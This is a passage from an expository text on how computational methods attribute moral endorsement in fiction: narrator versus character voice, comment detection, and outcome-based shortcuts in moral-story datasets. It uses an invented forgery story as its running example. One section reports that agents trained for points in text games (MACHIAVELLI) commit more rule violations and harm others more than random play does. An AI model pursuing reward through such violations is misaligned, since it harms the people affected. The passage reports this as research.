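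Wiebe's rules would probably attribute the whole passage to Emma. It opens with a question, which the algorithm always treats as subjective, and no paragraph break ends her point of view. But the rules cannot record that the narrator's voice may be present too.

The students could record both voices, and working in groups seems to have made them more likely to do so. Three groups discussed the first "must" before submitting an answer, and all three named Emma and the narrator as possible sources. Of six students who worked alone, one saw both possibilities, three chose a single voice and two missed the word. Under the guidelines, everyone had to mark every possible reading and tag the narrator as speaker by default, so the groups' agreement partly reflects their instructions. The comparison is also very small, but it suggests that annotators working alone tend to settle on one voice even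 when they are told to mark every possible reading.

Irony makes the problem worse. *Pride and Prejudice* opens with "a truth universally acknowledged", that a rich single man must want a wife. The grammar makes this look like the narrator's own generalization. *Case Study* traces it mainly to Mrs. Bennet, who has five daughters to marry off, and to the voice of her community. A program that read the sentence literally would record Austen's narrator as endorsing a view she is mocking.

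### How well programs separate the voices

The simplest method is to remove everything inside quotation marks and treat the rest as narration. *NightmareDiscourseBench* (Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh, 2026) reports that researchers working on English fiction often do this and seldom say how accurate it is. The method fails completely on Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), which introduces speech with phrases such as "Said he" and uses no quotation marks.

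A program that deletes all quoted text as dialogue can also delete the evidence of the narrator's stance that it is supposed to collect. In Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, the narrator remarks that arriving early at the opera was "not the thing". Nobody in the scene is speaking, and the quotation marks convey the narrator's irony about New York manners.

Carroll and colleagues assembled 12 difficult samples to test programs on speech, thought and embedded texts such as letters. They also warn that LitBank, the largest collection of this kind, takes only the first 2,000 words of each novel. Openings tend to be more orderly and contain less speech than later passages, so a program that does well on LitBank may do worse in the middle of a book.

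For free indirect discourse, quotation marks are no help at all. Brunner, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *To BERT or not to BERT*, trained programs to find four ways of presenting speech, thought and writing in German texts. They scored them with the *F-score*, which combines precision and recall in one figure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives their best scores, with the agreement between human annotators on the same measure.

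| Form | Example, in translation | Best program (%) | Human annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Then he said: "I'm hungry." | 85 | 94 |
| Indirect | He asked where the food was. | 76 | 75 |
| Reported | He talked about lunch. | 60 | 56 |
| Free indirect | Where should he ever find lunch here? | 59 | 69 |

The 59 percent score for free indirect discourse combines 78 percent precision with only 47 percent recall. The program was usually right when it flagged a passage, but it missed more than half of the free indirect discourse. The missed text would stay in the narration, and a later step would count characters' opinions as the narrator's. A single person labeled the test excerpts, which came from dime novels, so the figure may not carry over to more experimental fiction.

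Those programs needed training on labeled examples. In *Says Who?*, Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) gave language models only a set of definitions and asked them to label the *focalization* of 256 paragraphs from Stephen King novels. Focalization is the perspective through which a story provides its information. A passage can be internal (limited to one character's knowledge), external (limited to what an observer could see) or zero (told by a narrator with access to everyone's mind).

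GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, had an overall F-score of about 85 percent against labels that the annotators had settled by discussion or adjudication. Before settling the labels, the annotators had moderate agreement, with an alpha of 0.55 in the first round and 0.65 in the second. One difficulty was how to label a character's thoughts when they were written as plain narration, and the annotators eventually agreed to label them as internal.

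GPT-4o did much worse on zero focalization, where the narrator is all-knowing, than its overall score suggests. It scored 36 percent on these passages, compared with 89 percent on internal ones and 85 percent on external ones. Nine of the 17 models tested never used the zero focalization label. The 36 percent is a rough figure, because the scores imply that only about a dozen of the 256 paragraphs were of this kind. The weakness still matters here because an all-knowing narrator is the kind most likely to pass judgment openly, and the Ana story has one.

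Hicke and colleagues also found an easy way to identify doubtful cases. They ran GPT-4o three times on each paragraph and recorded the probability it assigned to its answer. The average probability was 0.96 when the three runs agreed and 0.72 when they didn't. A project could have human readers check the paragraphs on which the runs disagree.

Focalization and voice are related but different. A narrator can describe a room as a child sees it and still make an adult's joke about the child. So an "internal" focalization label is a reason to suspect that a judgment belongs to the character, but the judgment may still be the narrator's.

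### Finding the comments

Literary theorists use *comment* for a remark that interrupts the story to explain events, judge them or discuss the storytelling itself. Weimer, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *The (In-)Consistency of Literary Concepts*, looked for comments in 19 German works from 1616 to 1942, usually in the first 200 sentences or so. Under their definition, the action has to pause, and the passage has to do at least one of three things:

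- An *attitude comment* expresses how a speaker views or feels about something in the story.
- An *interpretive comment* explains events or adds information that changes how readers understand them.
- A *meta comment* is about the telling of the story, or about its being fiction.

Six students of German literature annotated the texts, usually two per text. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on grammatical features, punctuation and lists of emotional words.

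| What annotators and classifiers had to find | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Classifier's F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude comment | 0.44 | 28 |
| Interpretive comment | 0.26 | 36 |
| Meta comment | 0.71 | 48 |
| Attitude or interpretive comment, as one label | 0.49 | 47 |
| Any comment | 0.52 | Up to 59 |

The classifier did worst on attitude comments, which matter most for endorsement. It learned meta comment far better, even though the training texts contained only 588 clauses of meta comment and 1,887 of attitude comment, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the poor result.

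Weimer and colleagues conclude that "attitude" and "interpretation" are inconsistent concepts that group together passages with too little in common. They attribute this partly to *thick* terms, which describe and evaluate at once. If a narrator writes that someone did something "eagerly", some readers see approval or disapproval in the word and others see only a description.

Attitude and interpretation were also hard to tell apart. In Theodor Fontane's *Der Stechlin*, the old nobleman Dubslav says that we all more or less believe in a resurrection, and the narrator adds in brackets that Dubslav himself didn't. The researchers labeled the bracket as interpretation because it comes from the narrator, not Dubslav. But a reader could also take it as the narrator teasing Dubslav, which would make it an expression of attitude.

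Another possible explanation is that the classifiers were too weak. They saw three clauses at a time, while the annotators could draw on everything they had read. Weimer and colleagues considered this improbable, but later work by largely the same team suggests that it was part of the problem. In *Neither Telling nor Describing*, Gittel, Barth and colleagues (2024) used a version of BERT and raised the F-score for comment to 69 percent on the same two test novels. The model scored 74 percent on Christoph Martin Wieland's *Agathon* (1766) but only 51 percent on Anna Seghers's *The Seventh Cross* (1942). These scores are for comment as a whole, so they don't show how much a better model would help with attitude alone. The low human agreement on attitude is a reason not to expect a large improvement there.

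The definition counts characters as speakers. Direct speech was among the classifier's strongest clues to an attitude comment, so many of the attitudes it finds will belong to characters. The definition also requires a comment to pause the action. The first sentence of the Ana story calls her "kind and hard-working" without pausing the action, so the narrator's plainest praise would not count as a comment. Anyone reusing these tools to find the narrator's stance should also search for evaluative words inside ordinary narration, even though these are often the thick terms that annotators disagree about.

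Comments are also fairly scarce. Gittel and colleagues ran their classifier on 5,209 works of German fiction from 1700 to 1945. It labeled almost 18 percent of clauses in the longer texts as comment, and about 12 percent in the shortest. Only some of these comments express an attitude, and fewer are about whether an act was right, so for most acts in most stories, the correct label in the narrator's column will be "not addressed".

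### Deciding who is speaking

Once a project has listed the evaluative passages, it has to assign each one to a voice. Dönicke, Varachkina and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling Speaker Attribution in Narrative Texts With Biased and Bias-Adjustable Neural Networks*, studied how readers do this, using 1,712 passages of comment, generalization or apparent claims about the real world from ten German works. Six annotators, all students of German literature, attributed each clause to a character, the narrator, the author or some combination of these.

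Annotators might differ over the sentence in Wieland's *Agathon* that says language is no longer needed when souls communicate directly. One may read it as the narrator's description of two people in love, and another as Wieland's own view of how souls work. The guidelines told annotators how to record a reading but not how to reach one, and the researchers set no correct answers.

The annotators also answered 94 questions about their reading habits and beliefs about literature. For 25 question-label pairs, the answers correlated with how often people used the label, with a coefficient of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Thirteen of these pairs involved the label "author". Dönicke and colleagues had expected this, because texts seldom signal that the author is speaking, so readers have to rely on their own assumptions.

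Six people are too few to support a strong conclusion. If their answers had nothing to do with their labels, about three in ten questions would still produce a correlation of that size by chance. One annotator with extreme answers also accounted for much of the pattern. When the researchers left that person out, seven of the ten most strongly correlated questions no longer varied enough to qualify. However, none of the questionnaire's filler questions reached a correlation of 0.5. The idea that readers' beliefs about literature affect their choice of voice is plausible, but this study is only weak evidence for it.

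The researchers then trained a neural network to predict each annotator's labels from the clause, the surrounding sentences and a code identifying the annotator. The network was 88 percent accurate. They report this as a 23 percent improvement on the majority baseline, which puts the baseline at about 65 percent if they mean percentage points.

| What the network knew about the reader | Accuracy (%) |
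|---|---|
| Which of the six annotators it was imitating | 88 |
| Nothing, but it had trained on all six | 84 |
| Nothing, and it had never seen that annotator's labels | 81, on average |

Giving the network the annotator's identity added only four points, so most of what it learned came from the text. The questionnaire also didn't help it predict a new reader's labels when the researchers chose the relevant questions without looking at those labels. A project that wants the typical reading therefore doesn't need to give its annotators a personality test. But some annotators agreed much more closely with each other than with the rest, which is another reason to keep each person's labels.

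The network scored 88 percent on passages that people had already found and checked, and it got partial credit for each clause because the researchers scored the three labels separately. In a fully automatic version, the BERT classifier from Gittel and colleagues would first miss 39 percent of the comment clauses. If a second program attributed 84 percent of the rest correctly, the two together would find and correctly attribute about half of the comments (0.61 × 0.84 = 0.51). This estimate assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated, and the true figure is probably lower because of the partial credit.

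### Narrators who can't be trusted

Even when a judgment is clearly the narrator's, the story may not support it. Booth called a narrator *unreliable* when the narrator's values depart from those of the implied author. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can spot such narrators. Its dataset, TUNA, contains 817 first-person texts: 499 excerpts from fiction, 106 blog posts, 112 posts from a Reddit forum and 100 hotel reviews. Annotators with undergraduate or graduate training in English literature labeled each text for three types of unreliability.

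| Type | What makes the narrator unreliable | Labels to choose from | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Best average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-narrational | Verbal tics such as hedging, digressing or admitting to a poor memory | 2 | 0.75 | 64 |
| Inter-narrational | Another character's contradiction, or the narrator's own unreliable past, with no sign of change since | 3 | 0.71 | 36 |
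| Inter-textual | Resemblance to a stock figure: naïf, madman, rogue or clown | 5 | 0.73 | 31 |

The scores are *macro-averaged* F-scores. The researchers computed an F-score for each label and averaged them, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. If all labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 50, 33 and 20 percent on the three tasks. They weren't, so guessing would score lower, but the results are still poor. The best model on the first and third tasks was Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, after seeing one worked example. A reasoning model, o3-mini, scored at most 44 percent on the verbal tics.

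The annotators agreed well, so vague labels can't fully explain the models' errors here, though they might for attitude comments. The models seem to have had trouble with inference. They did best when the evidence was in particular phrases and worst when they had to form an impression of the narrator's character. All of them date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may do much better. Brei and colleagues released their texts and labels, so a project can test its own model on them before relying on it.

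A perfect score would solve only part of the problem, because two of the three types are mainly about whether the narrator has the facts right. "I think" and "it was so long ago" count as signs of unreliability, but a narrator who says such things may hold the values that the book supports. A cruel narrator with a good memory and a confident style shows none of those signs. The dataset also leaves out narrators who mean to deceive. The models scored lowest on the third type, the rogue, which comes closest to the question of endorsement because the rogue justifies his own bad conduct.

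The label sheet has separate columns for the narrator and the implied author, so it works for untrustworthy narrators too. If a narrator praises a theft, the labeler should mark the narrator's column "endorsed", however untrustworthy the narrator is. The labeler should fill in the implied author's column only after finding evidence in the rest of the story.

### Whose reproach is it?

The Ana story ends, "She sleeps well that year, better than she has a right to." The last seven words could be the judgment of the narrator, who knows that Ana is never found out and thinks she should have had a few bad nights. They could also be free indirect discourse. In the first person, they become something Ana might tell herself: "I'm sleeping better than I have a right to."

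The facts of the story are the same either way, but several labels change.

| Target and endorser | As the narrator's comment | As Ana's own thought |
|---|---|---|
| The forgery, judged by the narrator | Condemned, mildly (unsure) | Not addressed |
| The forgery, judged by Ana | Endorsed, apparently | Condemned, mildly (unsure) |
| The forgery, judged by the implied author | Left open | Left open |
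| Her sound sleep, judged by the narrator | Condemned, mildly | Not addressed |

If the thought is Ana's, her conscience is troubled after all. She did what she thought necessary and feels that she got off lightly, which makes her more sympathetic. The implied author's label for the forgery is still "left open", but now because the doubt comes from a decent person who may be too hard on herself, and nothing else in the story confirms it.

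The reproach in the last sentence is more likely the narrator's than Ana's. Wiebe's rules don't cover narrators who comment, but they include the useful principle that a thought with no "she thought" attached usually belongs to a character whose thoughts have already been presented. Nothing before the last sentence presents Ana's thoughts, and the narrator has already made a judgment in the first sentence by calling her kind. But if the sentence before the reproach had been "Ana still thinks about the signature on her way home", most readers would probably hear the reproach as hers instead of the narrator's.

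## Reading endorsement from what happens to characters

The narrator calls Ana kind and hard-working and reproaches her at the end, but otherwise makes no comment on her. In the rest of the story, the neighbour comes home, nobody catches Ana, and she gets a promotion. Many readers would take those results as approval. Storytellers have long followed the convention of poetic justice, under which good people prosper and bad people suffer. A reader who knows the convention can work backwards from it, taking a good outcome for the character as endorsement of the act and a bad outcome as condemnation.

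This rule covers far more of a story than the narrator's comments do, because most acts have consequences but narrators comment on few of them. It gives evidence about the implied author, not the narrator. The narrator may only be reporting Ana's promotion, but the implied author chose to put it in the plot.

### From acts to outcomes

To apply the rule, a program must find the acts, link each act to its outcome, and score that outcome. Here are the linking and scoring steps, done by hand for the forgery.

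| What happens next | Did the forgery cause it? | For Ana | For other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour comes home | Yes | Good | Very good for the neighbour |
| Nobody finds out | Partly; she may have been lucky | Good | The employer never learns of the deception |
| Ana gets a promotion | The story doesn't say | Good | No effect mentioned |
| Ana sleeps well | Probably not | Good | No effect mentioned |

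Linking outcomes to actions is the hardest part. The promotion comes after the forgery, but nothing in the story connects the two, and a program that pairs events by their order will count the promotion as a reward for the forgery. That isn't always a mistake, because a writer who puts a promotion straight after "never found out" may well want readers to connect them.

The score needs separate columns for the actor and for everyone else, because a successful theft is good for the thief and bad for the owner. In a single score, these outcomes would cancel out, or the program would record only the one the story describes at greater length.

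Early programs skipped the linking and scored only endings. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) describes an attempt to sort 212 German novels from 1750 to 1920 by whether they ended happily. An ending counted as happy if the main characters' situation improved towards the end or had been good throughout. The program divided each novel into segments and counted the emotional words in each. In *Analyzing Features for the Detection of Happy Endings in German Novels*, Jannidis, Reger and colleagues (2016) tried several ways of dividing the novels, since it isn't obvious where an ending begins. A happy ending can't show which of a novel's acts its author approved of, so later researchers turned to single acts.

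### Why the outcome gave the answer away

For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) collected 12,000 very short stories from crowd workers. Each writer chose a social norm as a prompt, then wrote a situation, a goal for one character, and two ways of reaching that goal. One way followed the norm and the other broke it, and each had a likely consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. If he keeps her on the leash for an hour's walk, she flops on the floor exhausted when they get home. If he lets her run loose, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

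The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify actions as moral or immoral. Each story has one action of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time. To see how much the model depended on familiar material, they divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways. The first test set had unusual norms, the second avoided words typical of moral or immoral actions, and the third had pairs of actions with nearly the same wording.

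| What the model saw | Unusual norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The action and the norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The action, norm, situation and goal | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding the consequence removed nearly all the remaining errors. Accuracy was almost as high, at 98 to 99 percent, when the model saw only the action and its consequence, without the norm or the situation. Emelin and colleagues explain that the writers tended to give moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones, so the model could "solve" the task from the tone of the consequence. They had told writers to avoid loaded words such as "steal" when describing actions, but a consequence such as a threat to call animal control reveals the answer without them.

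The model was using a *shortcut*, a surface cue that predicts the label without being what the label describes. A footnote in the paper suggests that good acts mostly do lead to good results in real life. That is plausible for dogs and leashes, but less so for forgery, which tempts people partly because it is often profitable.

For someone studying endorsement, though, the model's mistake is subtle. A writer who starts from "keep your dog on a leash" and invents an angry pedestrian is using the ending to support the norm, so reading approval from the ending is correct in such a story. The collection has very few stories whose ending doesn't match the verdict, so an accuracy of 0.99 is no evidence about what the model would do with Ana.

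### The same shortcut in film plots

A detector trained on these stories then supplied the labels for a much larger collection. The *CharMoral* dataset, which Bae and colleagues built from 1,337 film synopses, contains 103,836 acts, each with a label of "moral" or "immoral". People judged only a small sample of them. A four-stage program did the rest:

1. It cut each synopsis into blocks of three sentences and merged neighbouring blocks that featured the same main characters.
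2. GPT-4o listed what each character did in each segment.
3. GPT-4o then wrote a sentence each on the situation, the character's intention and the consequence, or "not exist" if it found none. It found a consequence for 79 percent of the acts.
4. A version of BERT trained on *Moral Stories*, which the researchers call the Moral Action Detector, read those sentences and judged the act.

Bae and colleagues next trained another BERT model on the finished labels and varied its input. The table gives its accuracy on *CharMoral* and on two collections it was not trained on. On *CharMoral*, always giving the more common answer would be right about 51 percent of the time.

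| Text given with the act | CharMoral | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Situation and intention | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consequence | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Situation, intention and consequence | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The labels in the first column come from the detector, so the scores measure how well a second program can predict the detector's answers. They don't show that a reader needs to know the consequence to judge an act. If the detector had learned to label acts by the mood of the consequence, the second program would need the consequence as input to reproduce those labels, which would produce the pattern in the table. The high scores on *Moral Stories* don't settle this, because the detector was trained on *Moral Stories*.

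The *Social Chemistry* column is more informative because its labels come from an independent source, not from the detector or a pair of invented endings. There, adding the consequence raised accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.85. Adding everything, which worked best on film plots, lowered accuracy to 0.71, the worst result in the column. Part of the drop may come from the material, since *Social Chemistry* consists of rules of thumb about actions, not plots.

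The other independent evidence is a comparison with nine graduate students. Adding only the consequence raised the detector's agreement with their majority verdict from 64 to 76 percent, and full context raised it to 92 percent. This suggests that context helps, but the 92 percent is just 46 of 50 acts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 81 to 97 percent.

The 50 acts may also have been easier than the rest. GPT-4, given the passage and the act, agreed with the students on 43 of them. The detector disagreed with the students on only 4, so it and GPT-4 must have agreed with each other on at least 39 of the 50 (78 percent). In a larger test on *CharMoral*, GPT-4o matched the detector's labels only 67 percent of the time. The tests used different models and gave them different text, so the figures don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that the 92 percent holds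 for the other 103,786 acts.

The students also judged the acts in context that GPT-4o had written. In one published example, a character named Maurice tells three people to run from frightened apes, and the "consequence" is that this "may lead to the group avoiding danger". This is a guess about what might happen. If a language model fills a gap in the plot with a favorable guess like this, the context already contains a partial judgment of the act, and both the detector and the human raters will see that judgment presented as an event.

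### Three labels from a bank robbery

The paper's main example comes from a synopsis of *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows*. Harry and two friends break into the bank Gringotts to steal a cup in which the villain Voldemort has hidden part of his soul.

| Act | Recorded intention | Recorded consequence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry persuades Griphook to help them reach the vault | To get the cup, in exchange for a sword | None | Moral |
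| Gringotts attacks the intruders | To protect the vaults and catch the intruders | The conflict escalates and the friends escape in chaos | Immoral |
| Harry grabs the cup | To take it and escape | Harry has a vision of Voldemort learning of the theft | Immoral |

These labels are odd as moral judgments. Planning the robbery is labeled "moral" and carrying it out "immoral", although Harry's purpose is the same both times. The bank's defense of its customers' property is also labeled "immoral". It is hard to find a view of theft that would give all three answers, but they do match the consequences. The act with no recorded consequence is "moral", and both acts followed by trouble are "immoral".

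Bae and colleagues picked these examples to explain their format, and three cases can't prove what the detector was doing. Anyone with the detector could find out by deleting the two unhappy consequences and running it again.

They are worse as labels of endorsement. The story presents the theft as a necessary step in defeating a murderer, and most readers would say the implied author approves of it. The recorded consequence is a setback for the heroes, because their enemy now knows their plan, but it is only the next event in the synopsis and not a punishment for taking the cup. Plots need setbacks to stay interesting, so a program that treats every setback as disapproval will often mislabel heroes' actions as condemned by the story.

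Such errors carry over into later analyses. Bae and colleagues count how often a character's label switches between "moral" and "immoral" from one segment to the next, and they call a character "morally dynamic" if the label switches at half or more of the opportunities. Harry's label switches between the two segments shown here. If the labels follow what happens to characters, some of those classed as morally dynamic will only have had changing luck.

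### When points reward bad behavior

Text-based computer games allow a cleaner test of the rule, because the reward is a number in the program and researchers can judge the acts separately. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) did this for 25 adventure games by Infocom, a 1980s company. Students spent six months learning the games' programming language and reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked every morally significant event as good or bad, noted whether it affected the player or others, and graded it from 1 to 3 (theft is a 2, for instance, and murder is a 3).

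The researchers then followed expert-written walkthroughs for reaching the full score and found that 17.2 percent of the rewarded actions were immoral. One game gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely. The absence of a reward or penalty can also mislead. A player who helps an old man gains no points, and a player who blows pepper in a butler's face loses none. In another scene, the player can help a victim, walk away, rob the victim or destroy evidence, and each choice scores zero. Anyone who inferred approval from points would therefore approve of some immoral actions and would have no basis for judging the choices in scenes like that one.

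The 17.2 percent depends on what the students counted as bad. They labeled an act as bad if it had a bad aspect, even if something else outweighed it, so killing in self-defence could count. They based their labels on moral traditions, not on what the game's writers thought of the act. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) checked the labels by showing crowd workers 210 moments from the games, each with the 15 turns before it. Five workers judged each moment. Agreement was relatively high on whether an act was good or bad, and the researchers used only that part of the labels to judge their own programs' behavior.

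MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark from 2023, covers 134 choose-your-own-path games with more than 572,000 scenes. It separately records points, rule violations such as stealing or deceiving, and harm to other characters' well-being. This separates effects on the actor from effects on others, as the Ana table requires. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained programs to collect points in ten of the games, chosen for their many kinds of violation.

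| How the program chose its actions | Share of available points (%) | Violations (random play = 100) | Harm to others (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 30 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for acts predicted to be harmful | 28 | 106 | 106 |

Programs that pursued points committed many more violations than programs that played at random, so a high score in these games is poor evidence of good conduct. But a penalty for harm removed most of the extra violations and lowered reward by only two percentage points. The games mostly fail to discourage bad behavior and seldom require it. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reported a similar result in one MACHIAVELLI game, where its method cut violations from 30.0 to 8.2 percent while keeping 76 percent of the reward.

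Points in a game mainly mark progress. The Quixote system, for example, rewarded bank robbers for moving the plot along. A novelist doesn't need to keep a player going and can choose an ending for its meaning. The rule may therefore fail less often in novels than in games, so 17 percent shouldn't be used as an estimate for fiction in general. Still, the games show that a plot can reward an act for reasons unrelated to approval.

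### People are swayed by outcomes too

People judge the same decision differently depending on how it turned out, so a project can't simply rely on human judges to correct programs that do the same. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment, this time with 692 participants. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition who had an operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and then they all rated the decision to operate.

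Those who read about a success rated the decision much higher. The difference in *Cohen's d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers, was between 0.77 and 1.1. At a *d* of 1.1, a randomly chosen person from the "success" group would rate the decision higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Even participants who said outcomes shouldn't count showed a difference of 0.64.

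How much an outcome affects people's judgments depends on what they are asked. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery described a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a filled bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the child is still standing there when she returns, and in the other he has drowned. Some participants read one version, and others read both.

| Question about the mother | Effect when people read one version (*d*) | Effect when people read both (*d*) | Gave both mothers the same rating (%) |
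|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it to leave him? | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89 |
| How blameworthy is she? | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87 |
| How impermissible was it? | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96 |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64 |

When people could compare the two mothers, nearly all of them decided that luck made no difference to how wrong the act was, but luck still affected their judgments about punishment. Annotators usually read only one version of a story, so we should expect ordinary labels to show the larger effects in the second column. A label sheet should therefore ask whether an act was wrong rather than what the character deserves.

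The effect arises partly because people who know about an accident think it was more likely all along. In a follow-up by Kneer and Machery, participants put the chance of an accident at 59 percent if the child had drowned and at 47 percent if he hadn't, and they were more willing to say that the unlucky mother should have seen the risk. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found the same pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 people. Of the three remedies they tried, having an expert state the actual risk worked best. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine a different outcome.

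Those cases involved carelessness, whereas Ana forges the signature on purpose. When an act is deliberate, its outcome may matter less to how wrong people think it is. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the research, describes an experiment in which Jenny welds metal beside a classmate. The experimenter varied whether Jenny wanted to burn the classmate, whether she thought the welding would do so, and whether it did. What she wanted and believed affected how wrong people thought the act was, while the result had almost no effect. How much people blamed her depended on the result as well.

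None of these experiments tested what a story endorses, but *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language*, a study of frowning while reading, comes closer. Participants read short stories about good and bad characters and rated how fair each story was. They rated stories about good characters as less fair when something bad happened than when something good happened. The pattern reversed for bad characters, though the gap was somewhat smaller. If readers already dislike a character, a happy ending for that character looks unjust, and the author may have meant it to. For the same reason, the punishment in a story about a martyr doesn't show that the story condemns the punished act.

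### Changing only the outcome

To find out whether a program depends on outcomes, a project can rewrite a story's ending and leave everything else alone. The four rewrites of the Ana story below all keep the same act, motive, description of Ana and closing reproach.

| Version | The changed part | Forgery, according to a program that reads only outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The neighbour comes home. Ana is never found out and is promoted in the spring. | Endorsed |
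| Ana pays | The neighbour comes home. Ana is found out and dismissed in the spring. | Condemned, or mixed |
| The rescue fails | The neighbour dies in jail before the papers arrive. Ana is never found out and is promoted in the spring. | Condemned, or mixed |
| Unrelated bad luck | The neighbour comes home. Ana is never found out, but loses her job in the spring when the firm closes. | Condemned, or mixed |
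| Same outcome, new words | The neighbour is released. Nobody learns what Ana did, and by spring she has a better post. | Endorsed |

Whether a changed label is a mistake depends on whose judgment the label records. Suppose it records whether readers think Ana was wrong to sign her employer's name. Ana couldn't have known that the neighbour would die or that the firm would close, so those endings shouldn't change the label. A label for the narrator's judgment shouldn't change either, because the narrator's words about her are the same in every version.

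The ending does count as evidence of what the implied author thinks. An author who has Ana dismissed may be condemning the forgery, but given the fairness ratings, many readers would probably see a kind woman losing her job for freeing an innocent man and conclude that the author was criticizing the employer. "Left open" is still the safest label for the dismissal version. The version in which the firm closes is the clearest test, because the misfortune has nothing to do with the forgery. A program that changes the implied author's label in that version has probably failed to link acts to their outcomes.

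The version that changes only the wording measures noise. Suppose a program labels 200 stories and changes its answer on 60 when the outcome changes, but also on 10 when only the wording does. Then about 50 of the changes, or 25 percent of the stories, are due to the outcome. Human readers can judge the same rewrites, with each person seeing one version. If their majority verdict changes on only 16 stories, or 8 percent, outcomes affect the program's labels about three times as much as people's verdicts. Readers who see both versions will show how people judge the stories when they can compare them.

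The ending can also stay fixed while the act changes. In this version, Ana forges a neighbour's signature to take his house, and she still is never found out, gets promoted and sleeps well. A program that labels this theft "endorsed" bases that label on her promotion and ignores what she did.

A project collecting new stories can remove the shortcut by pairing every act with both a good and a bad outcome. A program that reads only outcomes will then get half the act labels right, which is no better than guessing. *Moral Stories* would be a convenient starting point, since each story already contains two acts and two consequences. The consequences need some editing before they can be swapped. For example, a dog that stayed on its leash can't easily jump on a stranger across the street.

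Researchers have run similar tests on language models, using moral dilemmas instead of finished stories. *Right vs. Right* (2024) added a bad result to the option a model had chosen and a good result to the other. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, switched in 21.0 and 31.9 percent of the dilemmas, respectively, while most of the other models switched less often. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared each model's decisions with and without a description of the consequences. The decisions matched 73 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model. Someone deciding what to do has good reason to consider the likely results, so a switch in these tests needn't be an error. But models differ widely in how much outcomes affect them, so a project should run the test on the model it plans to use.

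A University of Toronto report describes an experiment in which children heard the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, where George earns praise for confessing. They were three times as likely as children who heard other stories to admit that they had peeked during a game. When the researchers gave the tale an unhappy ending, that advantage disappeared. The experiment measured what the children did, not what they thought the story approved of, so they may have understood that George was right to confess but decided that confessing wasn't worth the trouble.

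## Reading endorsement from how warmly characters are portrayed

The Ana story also makes Ana likeable. The narrator introduces her as kind and hard-working, and the first thing she does is help someone in trouble. A reader who likes her may conclude that the story approves of what she does.

This inference relies on the assumption that storytellers make admired characters behave admirably, which is weak because it puts the same label on everything a character does. It implies that the story approves of Ana's hard work, her forgery and her untroubled sleep, although the story's last sentence contains a reproach about the sleep. Warmth is still worth measuring because most stories make it fairly clear whom readers should like, even when the narrator doesn't comment on an act and it has few consequences.

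### Words near a name, and what verbs imply

The simplest way to measure warmth is to collect the words near a character's name and look them up in lists of positive and negative words. In Ana's first sentence, such a program would probably count "kind" and "hard-working" in her favor and "forges", "jailed" and "mistake" against her, though two of those negative words describe the neighbour's bad luck. Counting words this way can also measure a story's subject matter instead of its attitude. Mitran and colleagues point out that in an earlier study of folktales, the top words for respect for authority included "father", "emperor" and "servant", which may only show that such characters are common in folktales.

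*Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) looks at verbs instead, because a verb often implies an attitude toward the people it connects. A *connotation frame* records what a verb implies about its subject and object in nine entries, each positive, neutral or negative. Three cover the writer's view of the subject, the writer's view of the object, and how the subject and object feel about each other. The other six record, for the subject and the object separately, whether the event is good for them, whether they have value, and how they probably feel.

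The table shows some of the entries for the researchers' own example, "x violated y", and a reading of "Ana frees the neighbour" using the same scheme.

| Entry | "x violated y" | "Ana frees the neighbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's view of the subject | Negative | Positive |
| Writer's view of the object | Positive (sympathy) | Positive |
| Feeling between the two | Negative | Positive |
| Effect on the object | Bad | Good |
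| Object's value | Positive | Positive |
| Object's state of mind | Unhappy | Happy |

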